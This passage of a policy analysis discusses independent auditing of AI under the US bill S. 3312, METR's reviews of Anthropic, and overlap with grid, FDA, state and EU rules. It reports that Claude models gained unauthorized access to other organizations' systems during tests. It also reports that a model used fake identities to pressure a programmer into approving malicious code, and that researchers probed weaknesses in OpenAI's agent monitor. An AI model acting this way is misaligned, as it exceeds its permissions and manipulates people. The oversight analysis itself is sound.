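4. It is qualified, with expertise in areas such as data privacy, security and AI risk management, and knows the type of system it is evaluating.

The bill does not define financial independence. An auditor might own no shares in a developer but still depend on it for 60 percent of its income. A limit on the share of income from any one client, perhaps 10 percent, would make the condition easier to enforce. The conditions also leave out recent employment, job offers and close personal relationships, all of which can affect an auditor's judgment.

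Under the U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, recommendations on evaluators' qualifications would come after the bill became law. In the 2024 version, NIST's guidelines would have recommended the expertise, licensing and accountability that evaluators should have. The 2025 version leaves this to an advisory committee of up to 20 people, including representatives of AI developers, evaluators, consumers and labor. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027 and every step took the full time allowed, NIST would publish its guidelines on 1 January 2028 and the committee would report by 31 March 2029.

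Commerce would also study whether enough capable evaluators exist, and whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could test AI. Congress needs both answers before it requires outside testing. The VET AI Act would not require it, so a company could ignore the guidelines or hire an evaluator that met none of the four conditions.

Testers' qualifications should include the ability to keep a test from affecting outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. Government testers have had similar trouble. During a test by Britain's AI Security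 Institute, another Anthropic model used fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor that can only send questions to a finished model can find some dangerous answers, but it learns little about their causes or the company's safeguards. In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and described three levels of access, from querying the model to studying its internal workings. The same month, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to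 deceive the auditor.

Independent researchers without a contract also face a legal risk, because a developer can close their accounts or sue them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith. Such a promise would help Commerce find faults cheaply, but volunteers will not cover every system or follow a fixed schedule.

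Deep access has already helped Anthropic find a gap in its own checks. When the company first searched for unauthorized intrusions, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found a fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and before METR had reviewed the new material. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

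In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Under the principles in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money.

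### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An earlier project shows how much a reviewer can miss with less access. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, several of which use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Such an argument gives no number to compare with a limit, so a reviewer has to judge whether it is persuasive.

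Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

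The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against the underlying records. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". The public could confirm even less, because the published version left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's prepublication review. A law should still remove companies' power to block or redact such reviews, since another company might use it.

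Outside reviewers can at least find weak reasoning by reading a company's report. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

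For a third project, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So although METR learned much more than it had in the earlier reviews, outsiders still had to trust its judgment. They also had to trust it on part of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data. That review agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed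 the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor with legal authority could have insisted on finishing it.

METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. The need for access can therefore make a tester as dependent on a company as a fee would. A common fund would not remove that dependence if the company could still decide who gets access and when it ends, so the law would have to guarantee access too.

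*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. During the eleven-week project, one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR would probably still meet the VET AI Act's independence conditions, which shows how little those conditions cover. But METR did publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and a stricter rule might exclude many of the people who understand these models best.

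Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy good safety practices, and other scientists could judge whether the investigators did their job well. Her argument is strongest for loss of control and applies less to a face recognition system, where an auditor can compare the number of errors with a fixed limit.

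Publishing a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help an attacker. A law could let companies request redactions but have Commerce decide whether to allow them. The auditor could then give Commerce the full evidence and publish its conclusions with a list of what was left out.

### Dividing the work

No single tester suits every AI risk, so a law could divide the work by what each test requires.

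| Subject of the test | Main tester | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Government | A second government team repeats close cases |
| Loss of control, security and internal safeguards | Auditor that Commerce assigns | Commerce rechecks part of every audit |
| Grid controllers and face recognition | Company, using a published test | Accredited laboratories recheck a random sample |
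| Routine updates | Company | Commerce can demand the logs |

The government has to run classified weapons tests, but private experts still have a role. Anthropic, for example, already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Limiting government testers to the classified tests would keep their queue short.

Dividing the tests between government testers and auditors creates a problem when one team measures the danger and the other measures the safeguards. Suppose government testers find that a model can help design a dangerous virus, and an auditor finds that the developer's filter blocks 99 percent of such requests. Each team could accept its own result if it assumed the other half of the system was safe. But someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). The Commerce official who decides whether a system passes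 should therefore receive both results and judge the whole system. Auditors should also be free to report a weapons risk to that official immediately.

Someone must also confirm that fixes work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks in the summer of 2026 looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. A law could require the same auditor to repeat the failed test within a month, at the company's expense.

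Wages for such audits would be small compared with the cost of a frontier model. METR's eleven-week project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a person-year, which would cost about $160,000 at $300,000 per expert per year. Assessing five developers four times a year each would take about 11 experts. A full safety audit would cover more questions than METR did and might need several times as many people. Finding that many experts without close ties to the companies would be harder than paying them, so Commerce would probably have to train some of its own auditors.

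## How would it fit with other regulators and laws?

Certification under S. 3312 would add another requirement to those that already apply to many critical-impact systems. Suppose a vendor in Ohio builds an AI grid controller on another company's frontier model and sells copies to private utilities in Montana, California, New York and Germany. The table lists the authorities that could ask for evidence about the controller's safety.

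| Authority | What it can require | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, under S. 3312 | A risk assessment and a certificate | The American utilities | Never enacted |
| Federal electricity regulators | Reliability and cybersecurity standards | The American utilities | In force |
| State utility commissions | Rules for local power lines, and approval of costs passed on to customers | The utilities they regulate | In force |
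| Montana | A risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | The Montana utility | In force |
| California and New York | A safety framework and incident reports | The frontier model's developer | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York |
| European Union | A declaration that the controller meets the AI Act | The vendor | From 2 December 2027 |

The vendor would sign the European declaration, but each American utility would sign its own certificate for a product it did not build. Many of the other duties overlap without conflicting, since obeying one does not make it hard to obey another. The Montana utility, for example, could probably reuse its federal risk assessment, because Montana accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements.

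### What electricity regulators already cover

In August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A fault in one utility's alarm software kept its operators from noticing the problem as it grew. Two years later Congress made grid reliability standards binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, about five times the basic fine in S. 3312.

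These standards already require a utility to keep its lines within their operating limits, so it can face a penalty for an overload whether a person or a program caused it. The utility must also staff its main control rooms with certified operators, manage the security risks of its suppliers, and test software changes at its most important control centers. But the standards don't set a pass mark that an AI controller's decisions must meet before the utility switches it on. They also exclude local distribution lines, which state commissions regulate.

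Commerce could fill that gap, but a poorly designed standard would conflict with NERC's rules on security patches. Utilities must check for new patches for their important control systems at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. If Commerce required 60 days of retesting after every change, a utility would have to leave a known security flaw in its controller for weeks to keep its certificate valid.

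Congress could avoid this by leaving the controller entirely to FERC and NERC, which know the grid much better than Commerce does. But their process can be slow. FERC ordered a supply-chain security standard in July 2016, and utilities did not have to comply until October 2020. Utilities also vote on the standards that bind them and help draft them. A better division would have NIST design the test and FERC decide when a utility must pass it, with one set of results satisfying both agencies.

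### What the FDA already covers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually regulates software sold for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The maker of a moderate-risk device normally has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest devices need stronger evidence, often from clinical trials. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, so the federal government already reviews some AI products before sale.

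Under a 2022 law, the FDA can also approve updates in advance. A maker submits a plan describing future changes and the tests it will run on them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without further approval. For example, a maker of stroke-detection software could retrain it on new scans every three months, as long as each version passed the agreed tests. S. 3312 has no such provision, but Commerce could write one into its standards for grid controllers.

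The FDA's authority depends mostly on what the maker intends the product to do, so a general chatbot that doctors consult on their own initiative may fall outside it. Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for the advice. Hospital triage software could be regulated as a device or exempt, depending on its design. S. 3312 would add little in either case, because its critical-impact tier leaves out health care.

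### What S. 3312 would ask of other agencies

Sections 204 and 205 of the bill are meant to spread AI oversight through the government. Under the 2024 Senate text, NIST would write guidelines for overseeing high-impact systems, based on its voluntary risk framework. Fourteen named departments, from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs, would then write plans for their own sectors. For instance, the Department of Housing and Urban Development might plan how to check software that screens tenants.

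The White House budget office would monitor the work. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the main dates would be:

- 1 January 2028: NIST finishes its guidelines.
- 1 January 2029: The departments finish their plans and send them to the budget office and Congress.
- 1 February 2029: The departments send their first yearly progress reports.
- 1 March 2029: The budget office tells Congress which departments have not reported.
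- 1 April 2029: The budget office sends its comments on the reports to the departments.

The 2023 version gave agencies more freedom but made them explain how they used it. NIST would have written recommendations for each agency, which would have had 90 days to accept all, some or none of them. The agency would have had to give reasons for refusing, and the public could have obtained its answer. The committee replaced this with a duty to follow NIST's guidelines, but each department would write its own plan and face no penalty for a weak one. The public would also lose a clear record of which agencies had refused and why.

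The committee also made a drafting error in Section 205, which defines an "agency oversight plan" as the guideline NIST writes. On a literal reading, every department would report its progress on NIST's document instead of its own plan.

#### Duplicate reporting

The bill's main protection against duplication also changed. The 2023 text gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to work with other agencies to remove duplicate reporting duties for high-impact systems, and required the Secretary to do so again every year. Under the 2024 text, a company that manages its risks in line with another federal agency's rules or guidance automatically complies with the reporting section. For example, a bank that follows its supervisors' guidance on lending models would not have to send Commerce anything.

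This saves the bank work, but the exemption may be too broad. Supervisory guidance is generally not binding, and it may address a different risk, such as the bank losing money on bad loans. Commerce would then never see a report on whether the model treated applicants unlawfully. A narrower clause would excuse the bank only from questions its supervisor already asks, and require the supervisor to share the answers with Commerce.

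None of this helps the utility, because sections 204 and 205 and the clause on duplicate reports cover only high-impact systems. For critical-impact systems, the bill guards against duplicating international standards but does not mention federal ones. Commerce "may" cooperate with other agencies when it writes a standard. It must consult CISA about its certification plan but need not consult FERC.

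Another clause lets Commerce accept a single risk assessment from several critical-impact organizations that deploy a system together. This could help a vendor and a utility that share the work. But the clause refers to a "high-impact" system, apparently by mistake. Congress could correct the term and add a rule that a FERC standard replaces Commerce's wherever the two standards test the same thing.

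### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws the statute overrides. If it does not, courts ask whether a company could obey both laws and whether the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

S. 3312 has no clause displacing or protecting state AI laws. The omission is notable because the sponsors took so much else from the federal vehicle safety law. Under that law, once a federal standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one. The law also provides that meeting the federal standard does not protect a carmaker from lawsuits by injured people.

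S. 3312 does not mention state law, which would leave most state laws in place but invite litigation. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked an injury lawsuit over a 1987 car that had no driver's airbag, because federal officials had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If Commerce similarly let utilities choose between an automatic cutoff and a human check on the controller, a state that required the human check could lose in court.

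### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least as strict.

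New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June federal draft appeared.

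These laws would affect the grid controller only indirectly. Suppose the developer of the underlying model discovers a reportable incident at noon on 1 March 2027 and nobody is in immediate danger. It must tell New York by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. It could send both states much the same report by the earlier deadline and comply with both laws, though the duplication would take some staff time.

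President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He used it to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, tell Commerce to list the ones it considered onerous, and threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. To block either one, the government would have to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. No federal statute yet sets safety rules for frontier models, but a certification law could create such a conflict.

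### How far each proposal would go

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | None expressly | All, unless a court finds a conflict |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at the development of any AI model, for three years | General laws, and rules on deployment and use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and states' own purchasing and use |
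| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent the negotiators had not published | Not published |
| Bills of late 2026 | Those that conflict with the federal rule | Stronger state laws |

Obernolte and Trahan circulated the June draft, a broad bill, before the FRONTIER Act. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training a model, fine-tuning it, and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety thresholds.

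According to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal duties. But the draft would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call. Its section on model documentation offered only a pilot program for an optional template.

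The draft's binding safety duties covered only frontier developers with at least $50 million in revenue, but its bar on state laws covered "any artificial intelligence model". If the Ohio vendor had trained a small model of its own for the controller, the draft would have imposed no federal safety duties on the vendor and would have barred states from passing laws aimed at how it trained or tested that model.

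The line between development and use would also have been hard to apply. If the California utility retrained the controller on data from its own grid, it would count as a developer, because the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as one. A state rule requiring AI controllers to pass a test before deployment might then be void as a rule about development. A rule barring utilities from operating untested controllers would be more likely to survive, because it concerns use. The two rules have almost the same effect, so the outcome could depend on how the state worded its law.

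Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on the subjects the Act regulates. It would still override the main duties in the three state frontier laws, but the training-data law and any state rules for grid controllers would probably survive.

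The change partly satisfied at least one critic. In June, the Institute for Law & AI called the earlier draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. In July, Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

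The July bill also addresses overlap within the federal government. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, federal officials could restrict it on that ground only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. This should prevent a repeat of June's improvised use of export controls, unless officials gave a different reason, such as keeping the model from a foreign military.

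Stan reports that the Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed would also have overridden state AI laws. The bills of late 2026 leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer that met the federal minimum might still have to meet further requirements in California.

### One national rule or a federal minimum?

A single national rule would spare companies a patchwork of state requirements, as the Washington Examiner notes, but the savings would depend on the kind of rule. Companies can reuse most of a report's text for several states, but they can't reuse test results if each state sets different test conditions. If a full simulation of the controller cost $500,000 and ten states each specified different storms and equipment failures, the vendor would spend $5 million, compared with $500,000 under a single rule. A national rule would save money only on the testing common to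 all utilities, because each utility would still need to test the controller on its own grid.

A second reason for federal rules is fairness, since only Congress answers to voters in every state. A grid controller that fails in Ohio can black out New York, whose residents have no vote over Ohio's regulators. And if developers sell the same model everywhere, California's rules can in effect bind the whole country.

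Supporters of a federal minimum doubt that Congress will keep a national rule up to date. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. For example, the draft gave developers 15 days to report an ordinary incident, so New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline. And if a future Commerce Secretary stopped checking certificates, states that Congress had barred from acting could not step in.

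Obernolte and Trahan tried to limit this danger by ending the June draft's preemption after three years unless Congress renewed it. A time limit gives Congress a reason to return to the subject, but it would fit badly with a certification law like S. 3312. If both took effect on 1 January 2027, the bar on state laws would end on 1 January 2030. If the Commerce Department started late and took a year to write its first standard, that standard might take effect only a few weeks before the bar ended. States would then have been barred for almost three years from regulating something that no federal standard covered.

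The vehicle safety law suggests a better trigger, because it displaces a state standard only when a federal standard for the same aspect of performance is in effect. Under that model, Montana could keep its own test for grid controllers until Commerce issued one. The vendor would then have a single test to pass, and states would still control how utilities use the product and whether injured customers can sue.

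A federal minimum works better for other duties, such as reporting, whistleblower protection and human oversight. States can add to these rules without making a company redesign its product or repeat an expensive test. Electricity law already takes a similar approach, letting states act to keep power safe and reliable as long as their actions are consistent with the federal standards.

### How the controller would enter the European market

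The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. The vendor must then show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The procedure for showing this depends on the type of system.

| Type of system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Grid controllers and most other listed uses | The maker |
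| Biometric systems | The maker, if it has fully applied official European standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and elevators | Whoever checks the product under existing law, often an outside body |

The outside bodies are called notified bodies because national governments approve them and notify the European Commission. They are usually private testing companies. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside check, a government regulator checks it instead.

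For the controller, the vendor would set up a quality management system, compile a technical file and check the design against the act. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark that appears on many products sold in Europe, register the system and keep the file for ten years. As an American company, it would also need a representative in the EU. This is self-certification, as in S. 3312, but the European version requires a file that regulators can demand and does not let the vendor withhold trade secrets from them.

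After the postponement, these duties apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. A controller already on sale before the relevant date is exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly. A substantial change to a certified controller requires a new assessment, unless the vendor described the change in its original file. The FDA's advance plans work similarly, so one plan for future updates could serve both US and EU regulators if Commerce adopted the idea too. If the German utility retrained the controller substantially, it could take over the vendor's legal duties, as under the 2024 text of S. 3312.

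### Could a US certificate count in Europe?

An American certificate would not by itself satisfy the EU's AI Act. The act requires a declaration from the maker, while S. 3312 would have the user certify to the US government. The two would also cover different things, so a controller could meet an American limit on errors and still lack the logs or human controls that the EU requires.

The vendor could still use its American test results in Europe. Because it assesses the controller itself, it could include them in its European file as evidence of accuracy and robustness. This evidence would be strongest if both governments used the same test method. European standards bodies are still writing the official standards for the act, and a maker that follows them is legally presumed to comply. If those bodies and NIST both adopted an international test for grid controllers, the vendor could run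 it once and use the results in all four of its markets. S. 3312 allows for this, since its advisory committee would have to recommend ways to align Commerce's standards with international ones.

Face recognition would be harder, because a vendor that has not fully applied the European standards needs a notified body to assess its system. An American laboratory can act as a notified body only if the United States and the EU agree to it. A 1998 agreement lets approved American laboratories certify some products for Europe, such as radio equipment, but it does not cover AI. Negotiators would probably want to see Commerce's standards, and some years of enforcement, before extending the agreement to AI.
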